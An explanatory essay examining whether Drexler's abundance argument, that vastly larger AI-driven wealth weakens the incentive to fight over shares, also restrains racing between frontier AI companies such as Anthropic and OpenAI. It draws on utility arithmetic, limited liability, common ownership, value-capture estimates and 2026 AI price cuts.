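# Whether Abundance from AI Would Ease Competition Between AI Companies as Well as Between States

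## The abundance argument and the rivals it describes

The abundance argument is the claim that a very large expected increase in total resources lowers the incentive to fight over shares of them. If advanced AI is about to multiply the world's wealth many times over, a rival who settles for a fair share will end up far richer than today, and has little to gain from risking that share in a fight for a bigger one. Writers on AI mostly apply this reasoning to states, above all the United States and China, but the companies that build the technology also compete with each other. They may end up racing, meaning that each develops AI faster or less carefully than it would choose to if its rivals had to keep to the same pace. If the prospect of abundance reduces the incentive to go to war over territory, perhaps it also reduces the incentive to launch a model before testing it properly. That depends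 on what companies want and how much of the abundance they would receive.

### The companies at the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenues.

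The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a reasonable guide to the rival companies. The institute, an AI safety think tank, has a panel of experts grade the safety practices of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral, and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. (xAI now goes by SpaceXAI, the name used in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.) The institute publishes the grades because it thinks competitive pressure may reward profits over safety, and that bad grades might counteract this.

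The nine are not evenly matched. In July 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, conceded that Anthropic was ahead and that no other company had released a model as good, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. By late November the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, described a race between two companies, with Anthropic's sales running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic had just listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. OpenAI was still private, and Parekh put its value at $1.25 trillion. Each of the two leaders therefore has one very close rival and several more distant ones.

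### A pool that grows a thousandfold

The technology researcher Eric Drexler worked out the abundance argument step by step, first in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and later in an essay of the same title (2024). The goals in the title are those of rival people and institutions, not those of AI systems. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. This is a low bar, because an outcome in which one party takes every gain and the others gain nothing would meet it. Drexler uses "Paretotopia" to mean something more generous, a region of outcomes in which all parties see very large gains.

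The abundance comes from automation. In the talk, Drexler describes research and development as a bundle of tasks and expects AI to take over more and more of them, including those involved in making better AI. Productive capacity would then expand enormously. No one knows by how much, but Drexler uses a factor of one thousand as an example.

He starts, though, with a pool that does not grow. Its size is 1, and two actors, A and B, each hold 0.5. Whatever A gains, B loses, so the game is zero-sum.

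Drexler then assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that an actor's welfare rises with the logarithm of its holdings, so every doubling adds the same amount (ln 2, or about 0.69). Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is therefore worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This is one way to express diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each further unit of money or resources to add less to the holder's welfare than the one before. If A's holdings in the fixed pool rise from 0.5 to 0.9 at B's expense, A gains 0.59 units of utility and B loses 1.61, so grabbing lowers their combined welfare but still benefits A.

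If the pool grows by half, to 1.5, both actors can gain, and an equal split gives each of them 0.75. But the room for agreement is narrow, because if either takes more than two-thirds of the new total, the other falls below the 0.5 it began with. An actor that takes 90 percent leaves its rival with 0.15, less than a third of what the rival had before. Drexler accepts that the incentive to grab is still strong here, even though a 50 percent increase is large by the standards of ordinary growth.

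With a thousandfold increase the picture changes. An equal share is now 500, which adds ln(1,000), or 6.9 units of utility, to what each actor had at the start. Taking 90 percent instead adds only 0.59 more. The rival meanwhile keeps 100, two hundred times its original holding. In fact, once the pool has grown more than fivefold, a 90 percent grab no longer leaves the other side worse off than before, and at a thousandfold either actor could take up to 99.95 percent and still pass the Pareto test. Drexler argues from diagrams and leaves the sums to the audience, but they are short:

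| Size of the pool | Gain to each from an equal split | Extra gain from taking 90 percent instead | Change for the rival if the other takes 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.59 | +5.30 |

Grabbing more than doubles an actor's gain in the pool of 1.5, but improves on a fair deal by only about 9 percent in the pool of 1,000.

Drexler says nobody noticed this before because nobody had reason to. He puts the world economy's historical growth at around 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which a pool takes about twelve years to grow by half and some two hundred years to grow a thousandfold, which is longer than anyone plans for. A thousandfold expansion within the period that decision-makers actually think about would be new. The argument therefore depends on rivals seeing the abundance coming, and believing in it, while they are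 still deciding how to treat each other. Much of the 2018 talk is about how to arrange that, for instance by drafting agreements before most governments take the prospect seriously, so that the agreements are ready when events force a change of mind.

### What a fight would cost

So far, A can take 90 percent simply by deciding to, but in reality others would resist. "Greed brings risk," as Drexler puts it, and a conflict could wipe out A's share of the gains or, at worst, destroy far more. An actor that tries for everything risks 6.9 units of utility to gain another 0.59, so it would need to be very sure of winning for the attempt to make sense. Drexler concludes that each side does best to aim for a division that looks at least reasonably fair to the others.

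Other writers reached similar conclusions by treating shared gains as insurance. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most actors should welcome a scheme that redistributes some of the gains, because nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the idea to the United States and China in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that each country would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. The part of the gains that a party receives whether or not it leads can be called its guaranteed share, which is 20 percent in this example.

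The two options in that example have the same expected size, so a risk-neutral party, one that cares only about the expected amount, would be indifferent between them. Diminishing marginal utility is the only reason to prefer the guarantee, unless fighting also shrinks the total.

### Where the logarithm falls short

The third column of the table shows that the extra gain from grabbing is 0.59 in every row. Moving from 50 to 90 percent multiplies A's holdings by 1.8 whatever the size of the pool, and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59. Under Drexler's own assumption, then, the temptation to grab doesn't shrink as the pool grows, and only looks small next to the much larger gain from a fair split. An actor that could take 90 percent at no risk would do so just as readily in the pool of 1,000 as in the pool of 1.

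Drexler addresses the problem in a footnote to the essay. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption, and compares a rise to $200,000 with a choice between windfalls of $100 million and $200 million. Both cases involve a doubling, so a logarithmic model treats the two differences as equal, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler takes this to show that people value outcomes from where they stand now, and that to someone on $100,000 the two windfalls look much alike. He adds that his argument depends on decision-makers facing what amounts to a single step into a far richer world, rather than a series of incremental decisions.

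Suppose instead that the pool doubles ten times, which makes it roughly a thousand times larger, and that the actors settle their shares afresh at each doubling, starting from equal positions every time. A fair split then adds 0.69 at each step, and a grab adds another 0.59. The grab is therefore worth 85 percent more than a fair split at every decision, compared with 9 percent more, once, in the single leap. This makes it hard to apply the argument to business, because companies tend to decide on one model, one funding round and one data center at a time, which looks much more like the ten doublings than the single leap.

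There are two other ways to repair the argument without the single leap. One is to assume that utility flattens faster than a logarithm. Economists measure this with an index of relative risk aversion, on which logarithmic utility scores 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually score higher, and that US government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, the temptation shrinks as the pool grows. The extra utility from taking 90 percent of the thousandfold pool is about a sixteenth of what it was in the fixed pool. These figures are for people, though, and a corporation may behave quite differently.

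The other way to repair the argument is to count the losses from conflict, and this is probably the strongest part of the case. The gain from grabbing stays at 0.59, but an actor's loss if a fight wrecks the expansion rises from zero in the fixed pool to 6.9 in the largest one. Abundance then makes restraint more attractive, even under a plain logarithm, but only where fighting endangers the gains themselves. War between great powers plainly could do that, while ordinary commercial rivalry usually does not, since the market survives when a company loses a product race. An accident with a badly tested and very powerful model could also endanger the gains, and in that respect companies are in a position closer to that of states.

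### From nation-states to corporations

Drexler meant the model to be general, and in the essay he lists corporations alongside individuals and nation-states as actors whose interests conflict when they share a fixed pool. But most of his examples come from world politics. In the talk he says that a future of great abundance would make it look absurd to fight over resources in the South China Sea, and he hopes for policies that both the US military and the Chinese Communist Party could accept. By December 2024 he was writing in *AI Prospects*, the newsletter that carried the essay, that national strategies needed rethinking.

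Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the essay when they suggest that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict between countries. They refer readers to a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal for the contrary view that AI cannot end scarcity. They also warn that the same burst of growth could frighten states that expect a rival to overtake them.

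There is much less material on companies than on states. The guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by an admirer of his work, lists questions on which Drexler has not written much, including how far the economy will concentrate if only a few players can afford to build the largest models. That question bears closely on competition between frontier developers.

Drexler touches on business in another footnote to the essay, where he cautions that a framework built on resources can capture only one facet of a complex reality, even if one counts attention or market share as resources. He does not develop the point, but the market shares of all sellers add up to 100 percent however large the market grows. A company that wants revenue can therefore do very well out of growth while staying in second place, but one that wants to be the biggest is still competing for a fixed pool, as in Drexler's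 first step, however much abundance there is.

The same goes for rank and power in general. Economists call something a positional good if its value lies in having more of it than others do. Drexler thinks abundance somewhat softens the competition for such goods. In the talk he pictures a world where the present ranking by wealth remains, but billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He is less hopeful about people who want power over others. In the essay he calls that desire problematic and leaves it to a wider discussion of security.

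Bostrom and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary people. They think most would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives. That may well be true of a typical person but not of someone who sets out to build the most powerful technology in the world. A Pareto test based only on resources would not guard against that kind of ambition. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a country or company that was first to seize resources in space could come to dominate everyone else without making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

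### What has to be true of a company

Drexler's two actors value only resources, divide the whole pool between them, and get whatever they agree on. Real companies are more complicated, and four conditions would have to hold for the abundance argument to apply to competition between frontier developers.

1. Further gains have to be worth less and less to the company, or to whoever makes its decisions. Most people would not stake a secure fortune on a chance of a larger one. A firm that answers to investors with money in many other places might.

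2. The gain has to reach the rivals. In the model every unit of new wealth goes to A or to B. An AI company sells to customers, buys from chipmakers and pays taxes, and any of these could end up with most of the benefit. The world could become a thousand times richer while the developers' combined profits grew by much less, and one of them might take nearly all of those profits.

3. The company that comes second needs a share it can trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rivals have reason to agree on sharing only while the outcome is uncertain, because once superintelligence exists the winner no longer has an incentive to give anything up. A promise made beforehand is worth something only if the parties can hold the winner to it.

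4. The people in charge must not want power or first place so badly that no amount of wealth would make up for losing it.

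## Whether a company gains less from each further dollar

People tend to spend money on their most pressing needs first, so the first $20,000 a year pays for food and rent, while the last $20,000 of a million might pay for a nicer boat. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that some desires can be fully satisfied, after which more money does nothing for them. A company has no such needs. It pays its profits to shareholders or reinvests them on their behalf, and its trillionth dollar of profit buys shareholders as much as its first.

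Shareholders dislike risk, but they can avoid much of it by owning many companies. Suppose an investor has spread their savings equally over 100 companies, and one company can take a gamble with an even chance of tripling its value or destroying it. On average, the gamble raises the company's value by half. The investor's total wealth would rise by 2 percent or fall by 1 percent, and even someone with logarithmic utility would accept that gamble. The same person would refuse it if all their savings were in that one company, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Diversified shareholders therefore want each company to be risk-neutral.

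### The odds at which a grab pays

A risk-neutral company still has some reason to settle for a fair share. Drexler's two actors each hold 0.5 of a pool that is about to grow. Actor A can accept half of the larger pool or try for 90 percent. If the attempt fails, A keeps only the 0.5 it started with.

With logarithmic utility and a pool that grows to 1.5, accepting half adds ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41, to A's utility. A successful grab adds ln(1.35/0.5), or 0.99, and a failed one adds nothing. The grab is better than the fair split only if its chance of success is above 0.41/0.99, or 41 percent. If the pool grows to 1,000, the two gains are 6.91 and 7.50, so the chance has to be above 92 percent.

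A risk-neutral company values every unit equally. In the pool of 1.5, accepting half adds 0.25 to its holdings and a successful grab adds 0.85, so the grab is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 0.25/0.85, or 29 percent. In the pool of 1,000, the gains are 499.5 and 899.5, so the chance must be above 56 percent.

| Size of the pool | Break-even chance with logarithmic utility | Break-even chance if risk-neutral |
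|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 56% |

So abundance restrains a risk-neutral company too, and this matters a good deal when two companies are evenly matched. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning, both would fight over the pool of 1.5 and both would settle in the pool of 1,000. But a risk-neutral company's break-even chance never rises above 5/9, or 55.6 percent, which is the ratio of the 50 percent share to the 90 percent share, and most of the rise happens by the time the pool has grown tenfold. With logarithmic utility, the break-even chance keeps climbing towards 100 percent, and with the risk aversion of 1.4 in the US government's guidelines, it is already about 99 percent in the pool of 1,000. A company that puts its chances at 75 percent would therefore fight where a cautious person would settle. Front-runners are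 the companies most likely to have such odds.

The restraint on the risk-neutral company comes entirely from the 0.5 it can fall back on, which is substantial compared with a small pool but almost nothing compared with a huge one. If a failed attempt left the company with nothing, the break-even chance would be 5/9 whatever the size of the pool. A developer that already expects to disappear if it loses the race would therefore have no extra reason for restraint when forecasts of abundance rise.

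### Losses that stop at zero

Limited liability makes gambling even more attractive. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they do not have to cover the company's debts or the damage it causes, and their gains are not capped.

Suppose that A has promised to pay lenders and suppliers 400 out of the pool of 1,000. If it accepts half, its shareholders have 100 left after those payments. If it tries for 90 percent and succeeds, they have 500. If it fails, the company goes bankrupt and the shareholders get nothing, but limited liability means they don't owe the remaining 399.5. They therefore gain on average from the attempt if its chance of success is above 100/500, or 20 percent. Without limited liability, the threshold would go back to 56 percent. At a 20 percent chance, the attempt brings the company about 180 on average, compared with 500 from the fair split, and the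 creditors bear the loss.

Harm to outsiders has the same effect. If a company worth $100 billion releases a model that does $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most a tenth of that amount, even if the courts award every victim full compensation. A release can therefore have positive expected value for shareholders even when everyone else should expect to lose heavily from it.

AI developers have large fixed obligations. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. These sums are small next to the $1.5 trillion valuation at which the company sold its shares. Its shareholders have a great deal to lose, so these obligations alone should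 not push it towards desperate bets. A developer with similar commitments that was falling behind would have a much stronger incentive to make such bets. Even a company worth over a trillion dollars could not pay for the damage from a large enough accident.

### People with everything in one company

Managers and employees cannot spread their risks the way shareholders can, because their salary, their reputation and often most of their savings depend on one firm. They should see the gamble much as Drexler's actors do, and want odds closer to 92 percent than to 56. If they run the company in their own interest, it may well be more cautious than its shareholders would like.

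Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single special share, as Lichtenberg describes, while the shares that Amazon and Google own carry no vote. OpenAI's controlling owner, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, also has a concentrated holding. Its interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave out about $41 million in grants that year, so nearly all the good it could do with this money lies in the future and depends on how OpenAI fares.

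This may not make the developers careful, though. Companies often pay senior staff partly in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero, so the holder's losses are limited just as a shareholder's are. Employees who have already sold enough shares to live on comfortably have much less to fear from the company failing. And diminishing marginal utility applies to personal consumption. A foundation, or a founder who plans to give the money away, may find that the second hundred billion dollars does nearly as much good as the first, and so be almost as risk-neutral as an index fund.

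### Shareholders who are also people

One reply is that companies ultimately belong to people. Pension savers, like anyone else, gain less from each further dollar, so perhaps the companies they own should act as if the same were true of them.

Finance theory partly supports this. An investor values a future payment according to how badly they will need the money when it comes. If AI makes everyone rich, its profits will arrive when investors have less need for them. For someone with a relative risk aversion of 4, a fairly common assumption in finance, a dollar that arrives after their consumption has risen by half is worth about a fifth as much as a dollar today.

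This lowers the value of the whole prize but gives a company little more reason to share it. A diversified shareholder will be about equally rich in the abundant world whether A gets 50 percent of the pool or 90 percent, so the same discount applies to both outcomes and cancels out of the ratio between them. As long as the pool grows whoever wins, the break-even chance stays at 56 percent. The discount does weaken the case for investing heavily in AI in the first place, or for hurrying to reach abundance a few years early.

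Shareholders may also doubt that they will be among the people who get rich. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a "singularity" in which AI suddenly raises total output but takes income away from the typical household. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and had AI agents produce most of the text and analysis. In the main case, total consumption jumps by 50 percent but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less than before. With the risk aversion of 4 that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before the jump. If the household's share had stayed the same, an extra dollar would be worth about a fifth as much as before.

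AI shares are worth owning in that situation because they work as insurance. Their dividends more than triple in the singularity, while those of other companies rise by only a fifth, so they pay out most when the household has lost wages and needs the money. Investors will therefore pay extra for them. If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent a year, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. At 0.1 percent a year, the gap almost disappears, with ratios of 10.4 and 9.8. Possible extinction also narrows the gap, because investors who die can't use the dividends. If one singularity in five wipes out humanity, AI shares at the 1 percent probability are 1.7 times as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends, instead of twice as expensive.

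Chen builds on a 2012 model by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, in which investors accept lower returns on growth stocks because these protect them against being displaced by innovation. Chen chose the size of the jump and the degree of risk aversion rather than measuring them, so the figures for AI are only illustrations. With a risk aversion of 1.4, a dollar after the same fall in consumption would be worth only about 1.5 times as much as a dollar before it, and the insurance would be worth less.

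The protection is also only partial, because ordinary savers cannot buy founders' stakes, shares in most private companies, or shares in companies that do not exist yet. In Chen's model, if they could buy these, they could insure themselves fully and most of the extra value of AI shares would vanish. People who live on their wages and have no savings cannot buy this insurance, although they may need it most.

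Government transfers could reduce households' need for AI shares as insurance. Chen considers a larger singularity in which output grows tenfold but household consumption would halve without help. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption, paid to households, would raise household consumption to about 3.5 times its earlier level, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted. AI shares would then be less useful as insurance and would lose value. So shareholders will care less about further AI profits if they expect to benefit from abundance in some other way. If they expect to live mainly on their shares, each dollar of AI profit may be worth more to them than a dollar today, and diminishing marginal utility gives the company no reason to hold back.

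### Owning both sides of the race

Someone who buys AI shares as insurance would be wise to buy shares in all the leading developers, since nobody knows which will win. That leads to common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in several competing companies. Shareholders who diversify worry less about a gamble by any one company. But if they also own its rival, they gain nothing from a gamble that only moves profits from one to the other.

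*Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains the theory that firms with common owners will aim for some combination of their own profits and their competitors', which may weaken competition. One can write company A's goal as its own profit plus *w* times company B's profit. The weight *w* is 0 if the companies have no owners in common, and 1 if each owner holds the same share of both companies and the managers do exactly what these owners want.

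Suppose B gets whatever A does not get from the pool of 1,000. Winning 90 percent instead of accepting half then moves 400 units from B to A. A positive *w* makes A care less about that transfer, but it reduces the gain from winning and the loss from failing by the same proportion, so the break-even chance is still 56 percent. If fighting has a cost, however, the break-even chance rises with *w*. When the attempt costs A 100 units whether or not it succeeds, the break-even chance is 67 percent if *w* is 0 and 78 percent if *w* is 0.5. If *w* is 0.75, A gains nothing on balance even when it is certain to win. It gains 400 units, but it counts B's loss as 300 and spends 100 on the fight.

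The best-known evidence that common ownership weakens competition comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014) recalculated the concentration of the US airline industry to account for the airlines' common shareholders. This raised measured concentration by ten times the amount that antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. Following individual routes over time, they found that ticket prices tended to rise where common ownership did. An outside cause could have raised both, so they also looked only at ownership changes that resulted from two large investors combining, and the link with prices held. In *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (2021), Tecu wrote that common ownership was "likely causing" higher fares.

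One group of critics ran placebo tests and concluded that common ownership had no anticompetitive effect on airlines, but Azar and colleagues disputed the tests in a published reply. A later paper, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that airline prices rose with common ownership inside the industry but fell when the airlines' shareholders also owned companies in other industries. Holdings by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three big managers of index funds, were associated with lower fares, while holdings by other common owners were associated with higher ones. This makes sense because an index fund owns shares in many businesses that buy plane tickets as well as in the airlines, so high fares cost it money too.

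The same probably holds for AI. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic joined MSCI's large cap index soon after its listing, so funds that track the index have to own it, along with listed rivals such as Google's parent company, Alphabet. These funds also own banks, retailers and drug companies that buy AI services, so they have little to gain from high AI prices and might be happy with fierce price competition. They do have a reason to want careful testing, since an accident that damaged the whole economy would hurt everything they own. But the airline studies measured fares, so they are weak evidence at best about how fast a company develops a product or how well it tests it.

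### Rivals that own each other

A few technology companies own much larger stakes in AI developers than one would expect from their other investments. After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg, and Amazon could reach 23.6 percent by converting all its notes into shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. At the listing, a group of suppliers bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Microsoft was among the other buyers.

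Three of these four companies have also invested in OpenAI. OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon's investment gave it roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft owns about 27 percent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026).

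The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such stakes "clear hedges" on the investors' own AI work. In the quarter to June 2026, for example, Microsoft (2026) recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic, while IT之家 put the fall in the value of Microsoft's OpenAI stake at about $600 million. An investor with stakes in both leaders can do well without caring much which is ahead.

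It is less clear that the hedge changes how anyone competes. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same customers as Anthropic. For each dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Anthropic, Google loses about 13 cents through its stake and is still 87 cents better off. In the example where the attempt costs 100 units, a weight of 0.134 raises the break-even chance from 67 percent to 68 percent. The 23.6 percent stake that Amazon could reach would raise it only to 70 percent. These sums apply to the investors' own AI products, and Google's stake gives Anthropic no matching reason to compete less hard with Google.

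Common ownership could soften the race between Anthropic and OpenAI only if the shared investors had some influence over what the two companies do. They have no votes at Anthropic, but they have commercial leverage. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies might put other customers' computing needs first, "including competitors in which they have invested". The FTC (2025), the US competition and consumer protection agency, published a staff report on such partnerships. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the agency's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

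An investor with this kind of leverage could in principle use it to slow a developer down. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so they earn more when the developers train larger models and serve more customers. Because they own shares in both leading developers, they have less reason to care which one wins, but as suppliers they would earn less if the race slowed down.

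## How much of the gain from AI the companies keep

In Drexler's model, A and B divide everything that AI produces, but real AI companies divide only the profit from selling it. Suppose a law firm pays a developer $200 for AI work that saves it $1,000, and the work costs the developer $150 to supply. The law firm gains $800 and the developer gains $50, so the developer keeps about 6 percent of the total gain, a share economists call value capture. A rival developer could take the $50 by winning the customer, but it couldn't take the $800 unless the law firm had no other supplier.

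The total benefit from AI and the amount its developers keep need not grow at the same rate. If the total grows a thousandfold while the developers' share drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, the amount they compete for grows a hundredfold. If their share drops to 0.01 percent, that amount doesn't grow at all.

### What innovators kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of how much of an innovation's value companies keep, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what a company earns from innovating, on top of the normal return on its capital. When an innovation makes production cheaper, the saving can go into lower prices or higher profits. Nordhaus worked out how prices and profits should move with productivity, then applied his equations to US businesses outside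 farming from 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. They captured around 7 percent at first, but this share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. At that rate it falls below 1 percent within ten years, while buyers keep benefiting. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that producers had kept only a tiny fraction of the value. The alchemist's fallacy is to expect a fortune from turning lead into gold, even though anyone who could do so cheaply would soon bring down the price of gold.

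The 2.2 percent is an average over half a century and over every source of higher productivity, including those no one could patent, such as better ways of running a warehouse. Some companies kept far more. The estimate also leaves out what innovators received as salaries. Frontier AI has only a few sellers, and a newcomer needs billions of dollars to compete, so its developers might well keep a larger share than the average innovator. The estimate is still a good reason not to assume that whoever creates an enormous benefit will keep much of it.

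### When equal models earn nothing

A simple example shows how competition passes the gain to buyers. Two companies sell models of equal quality, and each task costs either of them $1 to run. If one charges $1.10, the other can charge $1.09 and take all the customers, so the price ends up at $1 and neither makes a profit. Then the cost falls to a tenth of a cent. Competition lowers the price by the same amount, so customers save 99.9 cents a task and the companies still make no profit.

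Suppose company A's model makes fewer mistakes than company B's, and the difference is worth 20 cents a task to the customer. A can charge up to 20 cents a task more than B and still win the business. Or the two models might be equally good, but A's costs are 20 percent lower than B's.

| A's position | A's profit per task when B's cost is $1 | A's profit per task when B's cost is $0.001 |
|---|---|---|
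| Same quality, same cost | 0 | 0 |
| Better model, worth 20 cents more to the customer | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Same quality, costs 20 percent lower | 20 cents | 0.02 cents |

B earns nothing in any of these cases, and A's profit depends on the size of its lead. A lead in quality keeps its value when costs collapse, and may become worth much more because customers will run many more tasks at the lower price. A earns $200 million a year from its better model if it sells a billion tasks, and $20 billion if it sells 100 billion and customers value the improvement just as much on the extra tasks. Abundance for customers can therefore leave competition between sellers as intense as before, or make it more intense.

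This is a serious problem for the abundance argument. Drexler's actors could each have 500 by agreeing to an equal split, so a risk-neutral company needed a 56 percent chance of success before a grab was worth attempting. In the price example, two companies that settle for equal models get nothing, because their customers take the whole gain. All the profit goes to whichever company leads, so even a small chance of pulling ahead is worth pursuing, provided the expected profit covers the cost of the attempt.

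Real markets are less extreme. Habits and contracts keep some customers from switching, and a company has no reason to undercut a rival if it lacks the computing power to serve the rival's customers. The example also leaves out the cost of training the models. If prices cover only the cost of running them, neither company recovers what it spent on training, and eventually one of them must gain a lead, raise its prices or give up.

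### Falling prices in 2026

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports that OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in late June at $1 per million tokens that a customer sends and $6 per million that the model produces, then cut both prices by 80 percent on July 30. Woolf uses OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost to point out that, without the cut, Luna would have lost to V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

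In September OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents and 50 cents. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that these prices were at least 90 percent below those in June and that the model also scored better on benchmarks. OpenAI credited cheaper ways of running the models, so the cuts at least partly passed on lower costs, as in the example.

Anthropic released a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, within hours, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). Its tokens cost 20 percent less than those of Opus 5. *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes the American companies' turn towards value for money to Chinese open models that were winning customers. Developers of such open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and companies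 that rent out hardware can compete to offer it at the lowest price.

It is less clear how many businesses have switched. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, tracks what American businesses spend on AI. Only 3.6 percent of those on its platform used open-source or Chinese models, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). But *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the head of research at Silicon Data, which publishes a token price index, as saying that prices were falling partly because customers were moving work from frontier models to open ones. Both could be right, since Ramp's customers are only part of the market. A cheap alternative can also hold prices down without many users if the leading companies cut their prices to keep customers.

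Ramp's figures also suggest that a company can charge more when its models are ahead. Roytburg reports that by early September, businesses were paying Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. Some of that gap may come from customers choosing different sizes of model, but it would also fit with customers thinking Anthropic's models were better. The premium may not last long, though. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another when a new model comes out.

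### More use, little more spending

Lower prices would not hurt the developers if customers bought enough extra tokens to make up for them. People in the industry often expect this and call it the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption. Businesses used more AI in 2026, but by autumn their spending on it had almost stopped growing. In August and September, token use on Ramp's platform rose while spending stayed flat. In October, spending grew by 1.65 percent while the average price per token fell 21 percent over a month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which implies that use rose by nearly 30 percent.

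Over a longer period, sellers did better. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz 2026) uses Ramp data in which customers paid less than half as much per token, but spending still multiplied by 4.7 because token use multiplied by 11.1. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, considers it an open question whether growth in use will bring in enough revenue to pay for the data centers. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from it, and most of these are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so the totals could change a lot if a few hundred start-ups changed their habits.

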